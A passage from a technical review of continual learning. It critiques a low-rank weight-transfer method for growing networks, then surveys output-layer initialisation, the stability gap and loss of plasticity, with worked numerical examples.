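The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. The rank of V therefore cannot exceed the rank of W. Between the two hidden layers, at most 128 of V's 256 rows are independent. The limit makes no difference in the other two layers, because V has only 64 columns in one and 10 rows in the other. It also lasts only until step 4, when ordinary training can change each entry of V separately.

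Hahn and Raghavan call the method low-rank transfer, but it does not save parameters. In this example, A and B together have 135,268 entries, while the new network has 84,480 weights.

Even with W frozen, training A and B could in principle undo everything that W contained. If W has full rank, as a trained matrix normally does, some choice of A and B can turn it into any matrix V in the two outer layers, and into any V of rank 128 or less in the middle layer. How much of the old skill survives depends on the starting values of A and B and on the data used to train them.

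The paper gives two accounts of the starting values. The main text describes random matrices, which greatly increase the error before any training. For example, a two-unit network can compute the absolute value with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1. Suppose it is widened to three units. If the rows of A for the hidden layer are (0.6, 0.1), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3), the new input weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. If the rows of B for the output layer are (0.3, 0.1), (−0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, −0.5), the new output weights are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4. The other two matrices are single numbers, here set to 1. The widened network returns 0.16x for positive inputs and 0.06|x| for negative ones, a mean squared error of 1.99. Redrawing every weight of the same network gave 2.40, so a random transfer is hardly better than that until the training in step 2 repairs it.

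In the appendix, A and B instead start as identity matrices, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. V would then contain a copy of W, with zeros in the added rows and columns, and the wider network would give exactly the old outputs. However, the added units would have zero weights on both sides, so they would contribute nothing and receive no gradient. Without knowing which initialization the experiments used, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from training A and B and how much from an initialization that already preserved the old function.

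Step 2 can itself cause ordinary interference with the old tasks if A and B train only on the new task's data. The paper's pseudocode uses only the current task's data in this step, and the appendix describes the step's objective as a "reconstruction loss" without defining it.

### The four conditions

Hahn and Raghavan compared four ways of training on the same sequence of tasks:

- A fixed network keeps its architecture and a constant learning rate throughout.
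- A fixed network with heuristics keeps its architecture but adds three adjustments to training. The learning rate declines gradually. Each new task begins with 25 warm-up passes over its data, at a tenth of the usual learning rate and without replay. The balance between new data and replayed data then depends on how much harder the new task is than the last one.
- A re-initialised network uses the same heuristics and the architecture search, and gets new random weights whenever the architecture changes.
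- A transferred network also uses the heuristics and the search, but gets its new weights from A, W and B.

The most informative comparison is between the re-initialised and transferred networks, because they differ only in what happens to the weights. The best reference for both is the fixed network with heuristics, which is otherwise trained the same way, but Hahn and Raghavan mostly report gains over the plain fixed network.

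All four conditions use replay, with up to 200,000 stored examples. By default, the gradients from the replayed examples and the new task have equal weight. In the three conditions with heuristics, if the loss doubles from one task to the next, the weight on new data rises to 0.7 and the weight on replay falls to 0.2.

### Two tasks of handwritten digits

The clearest result in favour of the transfer comes from MNIST. A small convolutional network with hidden layers of 512 and 64 units learned to recognise the digits 0 to 4, then the digits 5 to 9. The transferred network averaged 94.5% accuracy, against 92.8% for the plain fixed network. It showed no forgetting, while the re-initialised network showed 3.4%. Hahn and Raghavan conclude that "random re-initialization after architecture changes leads to catastrophic forgetting".

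A loss of 3.4% is small for a result described as catastrophic. Hahn and Raghavan also give no forgetting figure in the text for the two fixed networks, so some of the 3.4% might be ordinary interference. They mention running some of their experiments with three random seeds, but not this one, so the size of the chance variation is unknown.

### Ten sine waves

In the regression experiments, the network learns to predict points on a sine curve whose height or horizontal shift differs between tasks. The network has four layers, with 64 units in each hidden layer, and trains for 500 passes over each task. The results below show the mean squared error after ten tasks, using three seeds; lower is better.

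| Condition | Average error | Backward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0256 | 0.0014 | 0.0227 |
| Fixed with heuristics | 0.0255 | 0.0012 | 0.0226 |
| Re-initialised | 0.0251 | 0.0014 | 0.0223 |
| Transferred | 0.0156 | 0.0005 | 0.0144 |

The transfer cut the average error by 39% compared with the plain fixed network. But the re-initialised network forgot no more than the fixed networks, and if anything slightly less. If discarding the trained weights caused lasting catastrophic forgetting, the re-initialised network should have forgotten more.

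One possible reason is that the networks without transfer had not learned much, so they had little to forget. In a shorter experiment with two sine tasks, Hahn and Raghavan observed that the fixed networks' loss did not fall after the new task arrived, and they describe learning as stagnating. In the ten-task experiment, the three conditions without transfer all ended within 0.0005 of one another.

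The transferred network's average error varied much more between seeds than the re-initialised network's, with standard deviations of 0.0027 and 0.0001 respectively. Hahn and Raghavan attribute this to the instability of architecture search. But both networks used the same search, so the variation more likely comes from the transfer.

In the two-task version, the re-initialised network's training loss was 7% lower than the fixed networks', and the transferred network improved on the plain fixed network by 33%. With five tasks and added noise, the transferred network's average error was only 4% lower than the plain fixed network's. The fixed networks' loss kept falling in that experiment, unlike in the other two, so transfer seems to help most when the fixed network's loss has stopped falling.

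### Loss spikes at the boundaries

Hahn and Raghavan also plotted the training loss over time and marked where the architecture changed. The re-initialised network's loss spiked at each task transition, while the transferred network moved between tasks more smoothly and had lower loss overall. This plot is the paper's most direct sign of a jump in loss at task boundaries.

However, the plotted loss combines the loss on the new task, the loss on replayed examples, and a regularisation term. A network with random weights does badly on the new task as well as the old ones, so the height of a spike does not show how much of it came from lost skill. The damage was temporary, since training with replay brought the loss back down each time.

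### Where the transfer failed

In a longer MNIST experiment, the transferred network did much better than the plain fixed network on the first three tasks, but its performance deteriorated sharply on the fourth. Hahn and Raghavan traced the problem to the way they had made the tasks. Each task rotated the digits by a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees and sheared them by the same angle. Shearing slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height, and the amount usually depends on the tangent of the angle, which becomes enormous near 90 degrees. The fourth task had an angle of 92 degrees, so its digits were probably close to unreadable. Poor accuracy on such images is at least partly a failure to learn, which a better transfer could not have prevented.

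Training A and B for more passes raised test accuracy and reduced forgetting. The protection that the transfer gives therefore depends on how much training goes into it.

### Graph classification

The last experiment used synthetic graphs (sets of points joined by links) with about 15 points each and five classes to tell apart. The classes stayed the same over ten tasks, but each task added more noise to the data and removed more links. The figures are averages over three seeds.

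| Condition | Average accuracy | Average forgetting | Tasks with some forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79.4% | 0.5% | 2 of 10 |
| Fixed with heuristics | 70.9% | 1.3% | 5 of 10 |
| Transferred | 89.3% | 3.6% | 8 of 10 |

The transferred network was almost ten points more accurate than the plain fixed network, but it forgot about seven times as much. Hahn and Raghavan consider the added accuracy worth the extra forgetting, and on accuracy alone they are right, since the transferred network remained more accurate even after forgetting. However, the result rules out any simple claim that the transfer prevents forgetting. The heuristics made the fixed network clearly worse, so the transferred network did well despite them.

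Hahn and Raghavan report no re-initialised condition here, so we cannot tell from their results whether the extra accuracy came from the new architecture or from keeping the old weights. The four conditions were meant to separate these two explanations.

### How much replay could hide

The conclusion that random re-initialisation causes catastrophic forgetting rests mainly on the 3.4% from two-task MNIST and on the loss spikes. Replay makes it hard to draw a stronger conclusion. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a store of 200,000 examples can hold every image from every earlier task. Training a re-initialised network for hundreds of passes on new and stored data together is nearly the same as retraining it from scratch on all the data, the compute-heavy standard procedure that the transfer was supposed to replace. The network's final score mainly reflects how well that procedure works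 and could hide a large jump at the task boundary, which would fit the sine results.

A large store can be realistic. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck*, argue that storage is now cheap and abundant, and that time on graphics processors is the main cost. If so, a fair comparison between the two networks has to include computing time.

### The extra training in the transfer

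The transferred network received more training than the re-initialised one. By default, A and B train for 500 passes at a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the base rate for the rest of training. Ordinary training then runs for another 500 passes per task in most of the experiments, and the re-initialised network gets only this part. At each change of architecture, the transferred network may therefore have had about twice as many passes over the data, half of them at the higher learning rate. Training A and B for longer gives better results, but the extra training could explain this as well as the idea that old knowledge is being carried across.

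The order of events also puts the re-initialised network at a disadvantage. In the pseudocode, the warm-up on the new task comes before the search and the re-initialisation. Re-initialising the weights discards whatever the network gained from the warm-up, while the transferred network can keep it.

### The effect of width

Both searched networks may also have ended up wider than the fixed ones, and width can affect forgetting by itself. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* reports that width has a surprisingly large effect. In experiments on small photographs, *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that extra width reduced forgetting over five tasks of 40 classes each, but not over five tasks of two classes each. Hahn and Raghavan did not train a fixed network that had the final width from the start, so their comparisons with the fixed networks cannot separate the benefit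 of being larger from the benefit of growing at the right moment.

Comparing the re-initialised and transferred networks is safer in this respect, since both use the search. But the two searches could still have chosen different architectures, because the decision to search depends on the loss, which depends on the weights.

### Inconsistent measures of forgetting

There is also a problem with the reported numbers. Hahn and Raghavan define backward transfer for their regression tasks as the error just after learning a task minus the error at the end, so a positive value means that old tasks have improved. It is positive in all four conditions of the ten-task sine experiment. Yet the same table lists forgetting of 0.0227 for the fixed network, whose average final error is only 0.0256. For both to be true, the error on a typical old task would have to start near 0.027, fall to about 0.003 during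 later tasks, and then climb back almost to where it began. It is hard to see why that would happen in every condition.

The forgetting figures may have a simpler explanation. The paper measures forgetting by comparing the final error on each old task with the lowest error at any earlier test, including tests from before the network trained on that task. If the code stored zeros for tests that nobody had run, every old task except the first would appear to have once had zero error. Forgetting would then equal the sum of the final errors on eight of the nine old tasks, divided by nine, which is about eight-ninths of the average error. For the three conditions without transfer, eight-ninths of the average error is 0.0228, 0.0227 and 0.0223, and the reported forgetting is 0.0227, 0.0226 and 0.0223. The match is not quite as close for the transferred network, at 0.0139 against 0.0144. This is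 a guess, which the published code could confirm or refute. If it is right, the forgetting column mostly repeats the average error, and the sine experiment provides almost no evidence about forgetting in either direction.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Hahn and Raghavan write that the transfer increased backward transfer, but their table shows a fall from 0.0014 to 0.0005. They label the formula for forgetting as forward transfer, although the table has a separate forward transfer column, which contains only zeros. The printed formula also measures forgetting only when the scores are errors. With accuracies, it would measure how far the final score is above the worst one, so the 3.4% in the MNIST experiment presumably comes from a different calculation that the paper does not give.

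### Support from other work

Hahn and Raghavan posted the paper on 27 January 2026. They do not appear to have revised it since, and no other group seems to have published a replication or a reply. A replication would take little compute, because the networks were small enough to run every experiment on a single laptop.

The general claim has independent support. *Overcoming Growth-Induced Forgetting in Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2024) reports that enlarging a network carelessly can severely damage its earlier knowledge, especially when the whole enlarged network has to answer without knowing which task an input belongs to. It adds that earlier methods that grow networks with random weights often overlooked this damage. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, use the term "function shock" for the disturbance that new units can cause to what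 a network already computes. The size and duration of the effect remain uncertain, as does how much of it Hahn and Raghavan's experiment captured.

### What a cleaner test would measure

There are two things to vary, the shape of the network and the fate of its weights, which gives four combinations:

| | Trained weights kept | Weights redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape | Ordinary sequential training | Missing |
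| Wider shape | Transferred network | Re-initialised network |

Hahn and Raghavan ran three of the four conditions, but not the one in which the network keeps its shape and its weights are redrawn between tasks. If that network forgot as much as the re-initialised wider network, discarding the weights would explain the forgetting, and the change of shape would be harmless. A fixed network with the final width from the start would show what the extra size contributes.

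The most important measurement, which also takes the least compute, is the sudden change in accuracy on the old tasks at the task boundary, which replay cannot mask. Testing the transferred network again after training A and B would show whether that training restores or damages the old skill. Linear probes would then show how much of the representation the transfer preserved.

The experiment would need replay stores of several sizes to follow the loss through later training. A run without a store is not informative on its own. When Lillo and Cheney trained small networks this way on pairs of MNIST digits in the class-incremental setting, every method fell to nearly the level of random guessing, including a network that never changed shape. Ordinary forgetting had hidden any effect of the architecture. When they added a store of 50 examples per class (500 images in all), networks that grew,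 shrank or kept the same shape performed about equally well. A store of that size might be small enough to leave the effect of a redraw visible.

The re-initialised network should get as many training steps as the transferred one, including the steps spent on A and B. A stricter control would run the whole transfer procedure with a random matrix in place of W. That network would have the same extra parameters and training but no old knowledge, so any remaining advantage of the real transfer must come from the trained weights.

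Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, used careful controls to test a method that adds and removes units while the network trains. When the method started from scratch, they compared it with ordinary networks at both its final size and its largest size, tuning the learning rate separately for each size. They also compared it with a version that made the same number of additions and removals but chose the units at random. They chose all their settings on one group of random seeds, wrote down in advance what would count as success, and then ran each comparison once on five new seeds. They repeated the experiments with two training algorithms, Adam and plain gradient descent. With Adam, their method beat ordinary networks of equal size on both of their long task sequences, but with plain gradient descent it only tied with them on one. Hahn and Raghavan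 used Adam or a close variant throughout, so their results might also differ under another algorithm.

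## Adding a new output layer for a new task

Engineers alter the output layer more often than any other part of a network between tasks. A classifier that has learned ten kinds of animal has ten output units, and an eleventh kind needs another unit with its own weights, which engineers usually set to random values. Adding the unit leaves the trained weights in the hidden layers unchanged, so it often does no harm at first. The damage comes later, when training passes errors back through the random weights into the hidden layers.

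There are three ways to provide the new outputs:

- Engineers can give the new task an output layer of its own and keep the old ones. If the network receives the task's identity with each input, its answers on old tasks do not change at the boundary.
- They can keep one shared layer and add units to it. The old units produce the same scores as before, but all the units now compete, and a random new unit could outscore the correct old one.
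- They can replace the old layer with a fresh one. The old skill then disappears at once, because the new layer is misaligned with the hidden layers. This is normal practice when the old classes no longer matter, and some engineers also do it periodically to keep a network able to learn.

When old and new classes share an output layer, the new units may compete only weakly with the old ones at first. Harun and Kanan (2025), in *A Good Start Matters*, added 73 randomly initialized units to a layer with 1,000 trained ones. Accuracy on the old classes stayed at 78.23%, while accuracy on the new classes was zero because the new units never had the highest output. So if the old output weights are kept, accuracy on the old classes barely changes when the new units are added, and any forgetting happens during later training.

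### How random output weights disturb the features below them

The simplest model with both parts has the output $v^{T}Bx$. The matrix B turns the input x into features, and the vector v holds the output weights. Let the loss be half the squared error, and let e be the output minus the correct answer. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = e\,Bx, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = e\,v\,x^{T}$$

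A gradient step on the example x therefore changes the features of any other input x′ by −η e (x · x′) v. The change is always along v, and its size depends on how much the two inputs overlap. If v is random, this direction is unrelated to what the features encode. If an old output layer with weights $v_A$ uses the same features, its output changes by −η e (x · x′)(v · $v_A$), which can have either sign.

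If the new output weights v start at zero, the first gradient step does not change the feature weights B, because the gradient for B has v as a factor. But that step changes v, so the features change too from the second step on.

Take a network with two inputs and a single feature, $x_1 + x_2$, so that B is (1, 1). The old task's output weight is 1 and stays frozen. To isolate the effect of the new output weight v, let the new task have the same correct answers as the old one, but only one training example, the input (1, 0) with correct output 1. The ideal v is 1. Training with very small steps changes only v and the first entry of B, b, and keeps v² − b² constant because v² and b² change at the same rate.

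| Starting v | Final v | Final B | New task's output for (0, 1), correct value 1 | Old task's output for (1, 0), correct value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.79 | (1.27, 1) | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.82 | (0.55, 1) | 1.82 | 0.55 |
| −2 | −1.82 | (−0.55, 1) | −1.82 | −0.55 |

Every row fits the training example exactly, so the damage doesn't show up in the training loss. The feature was already perfect for both tasks, but only the row with the right starting weight leaves it intact. Starting the weight at zero damages the feature less than the other two wrong starting weights do.

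### Fitting the output layer first

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this effect in general. It compares fine-tuning, which trains every layer, with linear probing, which trains only the new output layer on frozen features.

Their theory assumes a linear network like the one above, with several features, and training in infinitely small steps. The pretrained features are close to ideal for both the training data and the test data. The training examples also leave many directions of the input space unexplored, and the test inputs use some of those directions. Under these assumptions they prove that fine-tuning from a random or zero output layer has a minimum error on the test inputs, provided that the pretrained features are good enough. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping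 early cannot avoid it, and it grows with the mismatch between the starting output weights $v_0$ and the ideal ones $v_\star$:

$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2\right|$$

The proof uses the same reasoning as the small example. Training does not change features in directions absent from the training data, so the network's predictions there can be right only if v reaches its ideal value. But v and B change together, and by the time v has moved that far, the features in the training directions have changed too, so the predictions are wrong for one group of inputs or the other.

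Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to fit the output layer first with everything else frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. If the features are perfect, the fitted layer leaves no error, so the gradient on B is zero and fine-tuning changes no weights. They could not prove a matching result for imperfect features, where fine-tuning has an advantage because it can correct flaws that no output layer could make up for.

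They tested the three procedures on ten pairs of datasets with different training and test conditions. In one, the network trained on sketches of objects and was tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same categories. In another, it trained on satellite images of North America and was tested on images of Africa and Europe. The figures are average accuracies.

| Procedure | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data |
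|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random output layer | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The two-stage procedure matched or beat plain fine-tuning on all ten shifted datasets. When the stopping point and learning rate were chosen using the shifted test data, fine-tuning improved only to 61.3%, while probing reached 67.1%.

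Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved on a set of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted images. Fitting the output layer first cut both distances by a factor of almost twenty, which is good evidence for the mechanism behind this remedy. In the theory, features outside the training directions do not move at all, so the small difference between the two distances is weaker support for it.

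None of these experiments tested performance on an old task. The shifted images show the new task's classes in a different style, so applying the results to forgetting is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Like the shifted images, the old task's inputs are missing from the new training data, and its retained output layer was trained on the features as they were before.

### Limits of the remedy

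A random output layer damages some networks more than others. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a frozen probe on networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity. Fine-tuning did worse than the frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, while CBraMod gained accuracy in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to the random output layer, but its experiments did not include fitting that layer before fine-tuning.

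In *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) question whether pretrained features are already right for the new task. If the output layer fits the training data perfectly before fine-tuning, there is no error left to reduce, so the features cannot improve. The researchers write the change in an example's features at each step as a product of three factors: a slowly changing term for the hidden layers, a direction set by the output layer, and an "energy", which is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. Fitting the output layer for longer lowers the energy at the start of fine-tuning. When they adapted an ImageNet-pretrained network to STL-10, a smaller set of photographs, stopping the output layer's training before it converged gave the highest validation accuracy.

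Ren and colleagues then trained seven copies of a small network, fitting the output layer for a different length of time in each before fine-tuning, and swapped the output layers between the finished copies. Hidden layers fine-tuned after little or no fitting worked badly with the other copies' output layers, but this incompatibility almost vanished with longer fitting. This experiment is closer to the case where an old output layer has to work with changed features. It also suggests that the amount of fitting that is best for the new task may still let the features change too much for the old tasks. Ren and colleagues chose the amount by accuracy on the new task alone.

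*Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) studied CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP can produce its own output weights by encoding a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, so fine-tuning can begin with an output layer that already suits the features. Fine-tuning on photographs raised accuracy on photographs from 82.5% to 88.5%, but still lowered average accuracy on four other styles of picture from 58.3% to 54.7%. A well-matched output layer was therefore not enough to keep CLIP robust. The features also changed more on the other styles than on the training images, the opposite of what the distortion theory predicts. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to a weakening link between CLIP's image and text parts, and reduces it by penalising changes in the model's scores for random strings of text.

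A new task may also need a feature that the old network lacks. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a network that already has all but one of the hidden units it needs. If the output layer trains first, its weights compensate for the missing unit and settle at the wrong values. Fine-tuning from there did not bring the test loss to zero. They instead train both layers together, with the output layer learning much faster so that it keeps refitting as the features change. They prove that, in the limit of an infinitely faster output layer, the spare unit learns the missing feature and the old units stay in place while it does so. The proof requires the features to be perpendicular to one another, but the number of training examples needed does not grow with the number of old features.

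### The first step on a new class

When old and new classes share an output layer, the trained units for the old classes make the first weight updates on a new class especially large. A classifier turns its scores, called logits, into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

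Suppose a network trained on ten classes is given its first image of an eleventh and confidently classifies it as one of the old ones. That class has a logit of 10, while the nine other old classes and the new class have logits of 0. The new class gets a probability of 1 / (e¹⁰ + 10), or about 0.00005, so the loss is about 10. If the network spread its probability evenly over all eleven classes, the loss would be ln 11, or about 2.4.

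The gradient on each output unit's weights is the image's feature vector multiplied by the unit's probability minus its correct value. For the confident old unit this factor is 0.9995, so a gradient step lowers its score for any input with similar features, including images that do belong to the old class. If the network had spread its probability evenly across the output units, the factor for each old unit would be only 0.09. The gradient on the features is roughly the old unit's weights minus the new unit's, so the step also pushes the features towards the new unit's random weights.

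Replay barely counters this first step. If the network already classifies a stored image correctly, with a logit of 10 for the right class and 0 for every other class, the loss on that image is 0.00045. The gradient from that image is around 2,000 times smaller than the gradient from the new image, so a batch of half old and half new images changes the weights almost as if the old images were absent.

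### The stability gap

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found that this kind of early damage is widespread. Researchers had normally tested old tasks only after they finished training on a new one, but De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply just after each switch to a new task, then partly or fully recovered. They named this temporary drop the stability gap.

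In one experiment, a network with replay learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks, and its final average accuracy was 32.9%. Its lowest accuracy on each old task, at any step since it had learned that task, averaged 0.5%. Testing only once every thousand steps gave an average minimum of 3.6%, so infrequent tests miss part of the drop in accuracy.

The gap also appeared when no output units were added. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three rotated versions of the MNIST digits, with the same ten outputs throughout. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. They also found gaps under elastic weight consolidation and distillation when each task had its own output layer.

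They attribute the gap to the sizes of the gradients. As in the two-weight network, the old loss has almost no gradient at the boundary, so the replayed examples hardly affect the first steps. Replay starts to reduce the old loss only after the new data has moved the weights. Elastic weight consolidation has the same weakness, because its penalty is zero until some weight has changed. On this account, replay maintains old skills partly by relearning them.

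Storing more old data does not remove the stability gap. Kamath (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, found it in networks that kept training on all the old data, even when successive tasks came from the same distribution. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found it in agents that learn from rewards. The agents learned three versions of a simple balancing problem, each with its observations rotated differently, while continuing to practise every earlier version. The number of outputs and the rules of the problem stayed the same. For all four algorithms, performance on an old version dropped sharply after at least one transition.

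They then tested networks with weights on the straight line between the weights before and after training on each new version. For two of the algorithms, performance on the old version stayed high along this whole line. The weights could therefore have reached their new values without that performance dropping, but training had followed a different path. For the other two, performance fell along the line as well.

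Because of the stability gap, a system in use can fail at a familiar task in the middle of an update. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) adds that avoiding the gap would let a network learn new data in fewer updates. The gap can also cause a loss spike just after a task boundary in a network that never changes shape, so the timing of Hahn and Raghavan's spikes is not enough to show that redrawing the weights caused them.

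### How much of the gap lies in the output layer

A stability gap can occur without new output units, but they may account for much of it in class-incremental learning. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) trained networks with replay, giving each task its own group of output units and joining all the groups for prediction. Throughout training, they also classified the same features by choosing the class with the nearest average feature vector. In the version shown here, they computed these averages from all the training data so far. The gap is the largest drop in accuracy on an old task, as a percentage of its accuracy before the new task began.

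| Sequence | Gap with the trained output layer | Gap with nearest class averages |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, 5 tasks | 61.6% | 28.8% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, 10 tasks | 49.2% | 12.1% |

When the old averages were computed from only 2,000 stored images, the gap in the first sequence was 23.9%, still less than half the original. Łapacz and colleagues conclude that the output layer is the main source of the gap.

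The comparison somewhat favors the features, because the averages follow them as they move while the trained layer lags behind. The method therefore attributes to the output layer some misalignment that changes in the hidden layers helped to cause. The experiment also tested the network only once per pass over the data, so it could have missed the deepest part of the drop. Still, it does establish that most of the collapse could be repaired without changing the hidden layers.

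*STABLE* (2026) compares trained output layers with a classifier based on class averages, using three existing methods for adapting pretrained networks. On a sequence of 100 tasks, switching to class averages raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 68.6% for one method, from 27.4% to 70.4% for another and from 38.9% to 72.5% for the third. On a different sequence of 50 tasks, the gains were smaller, between 17 and 27 percentage points. Trained output layers tend to favour recent classes, and the paper suggests that this bias grows with the number of tasks. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that refitting only the output layer of a language model, with the rest frozen, recovers much of the performance that seemed to be forgotten, but notes that this does not make refitting a practical substitute for continual learning.

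### Starting weights computed from data

If random weights cause the large first loss, engineers can compute better starting weights from the new task's data before training. The simplest method sets each new unit's weights to the average feature vector of its class. This was routine by 2026, when *Meta-Learning Hyperparameters for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) described it as a detail of its set-up.

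Harun and Kanan propose the weights that minimise the squared error of the output layer on frozen features:

$$W = \frac{1}{C}\,M^{T}\left(\Sigma_T + \mu_G\,\mu_G^{T} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

Here C is the number of classes, the columns of M are the class averages, $\mu_G$ is the overall average, and $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of the features, which measures how they vary together. The small term λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, keeps the weights from growing too large.

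Multiplying by the inverse matrix reduces the influence of features that the classes share. Suppose two classes are equally common, and every input has features (3, 1) in one class and (3, −1) in the other. An input with features (3, 1) scores 10 for its own class and 8 for the other if the weights are the class averages, but 1 and 0 if they are the least-squares weights with λ = 0.

Harun and Kanan tested both choices on a network pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which then learned five tasks of 73 scene classes each, using replay. The figures below come from runs that trained only the output layer, with cross-entropy loss and up to 192,000 stored images. The first two columns give values from just after the first 73 units were added.

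| Starting weights | Old classes, before training | New classes, before training | Old classes, during training | New classes, during training | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.2% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 49.7% | 1 |
| Class averages | 77.9% | 21.1% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 3.1 |
| Least squares | 75.8% | 48.4% | 65.9% | 57.3% | 5.3 |

Speed is based on the number of steps each start needed to reach 95% of the random start's best new-class accuracy. Both computed starts helped the new classes considerably but did not help the old ones during training. Least squares also caused a small drop at the task boundary, lowering old-class accuracy by 2.4 points before training began, because the new units already had sensible weights and scored higher than the old units on some old images. The results were similar when the upper hidden layers were also trained. With a squared-error loss,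 the least-squares start lowered old-class accuracy by 1.4 points and the class-average start lowered it by 3.5.

Better starting weights therefore mainly help a network learn new classes quickly. The old classes may still need protection during the first steps of training, and some recent methods change those steps directly. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes raising the weight of new examples gradually from zero, and finds a much smaller temporary drop than with an abrupt switch. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) instead change the training algorithm to briefly scale up the activity of hidden units when the network's errors rise. This speeds up learning and, in their measurements, makes the loss less sensitive to each step. It shrank the temporary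 drop on sequences of digits and small photographs, in networks that kept training on all the old data.

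## Re-initialising parts of a network on purpose

Some engineers reset trained weights to random values on purpose. A network that has trained for a long time on changing data can become poor at learning anything new, and fresh random weights do not have that problem. However, the old weights may also hold a skill the network learned earlier, which the reset can erase.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new, and loss of plasticity is the gradual decline of that ability. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss by comparing two networks on the current task, one that has already trained on every earlier task and one that starts from new random weights. If $F(k)$ is the accuracy of the fresh network on task $k$, the loss of plasticity is $F(k) -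 R(k,k)$. This measure uses only the diagonal of the score table, while forgetting compares entries within a column, so a network can suffer from either problem without the other.

Preserving a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new tasks, can make it forget old ones, and preventing forgetting can reduce plasticity. Giving a network new random weights at every task boundary keeps it plastic but erases everything it has learned, while freezing it completely prevents both forgetting and learning. Elastic weight consolidation with a strong penalty had a milder version of the frozen network's problem, as it kept old skills well but learned new ones worse than plain training did.

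Researchers use the term "loss of plasticity" for two different failures. Some networks can no longer fit their training data, while others fit it but do worse on new examples than a fresh network would. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams described the second failure in 2020. They trained a network on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and it was less accurate than a network trained on all of it from scratch. The first half stayed in the training data throughout, so forgetting cannot explain the result.

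### Two thousand pairs of photographs

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed how large the decline can be. Each task in their Continual ImageNet test is to tell apart a new pair of ImageNet classes, drawn at random. Accuracy on the current pair fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

They also trained a residual network on CIFAR-100, starting with five classes and adding five more at a time while keeping the old classes in the data. Incremental training did better than retraining from scratch at first, but it was about five percentage points worse by the time all 100 classes had been added.

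No one has identified a single cause of loss of plasticity. Networks that have lost plasticity often contain many units that output zero for every input, unusually large weights, and features that vary along only a few directions. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) connects these symptoms through the curvature of the loss. In a linear approximation, the error on a new task splits into independent components, and $K$ gradient steps with learning rate η shrink a component with curvature λ to $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$ of its starting size. After 500 steps, 0.7% of the component remains if ηλ is 0.01, but 95% remains if ηλ is 0.0001. In the paper's experiments, the networks that lost plasticity started new tasks with useful curvature in only a few directions. On this account, a network with fresh random weights learns well because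 its curvature is spread over many directions.

### Renewing one unit at a time

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of re-initialisation to ordinary training. It keeps a running utility score $u$ for each hidden unit and updates it after every gradient step:

$$u \leftarrow d\,u + (1-d)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's activity, the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights, and $d$ is a decay rate such as 0.99. The score is high for a unit that is active and has large weights to the next layer. The algorithm then works as follows:

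1. It adds up a small fraction of a unit at every step, set by the replacement rate, until the total reaches one whole unit.
2. It picks the unit with the lowest utility, leaving out units that it renewed only recently.
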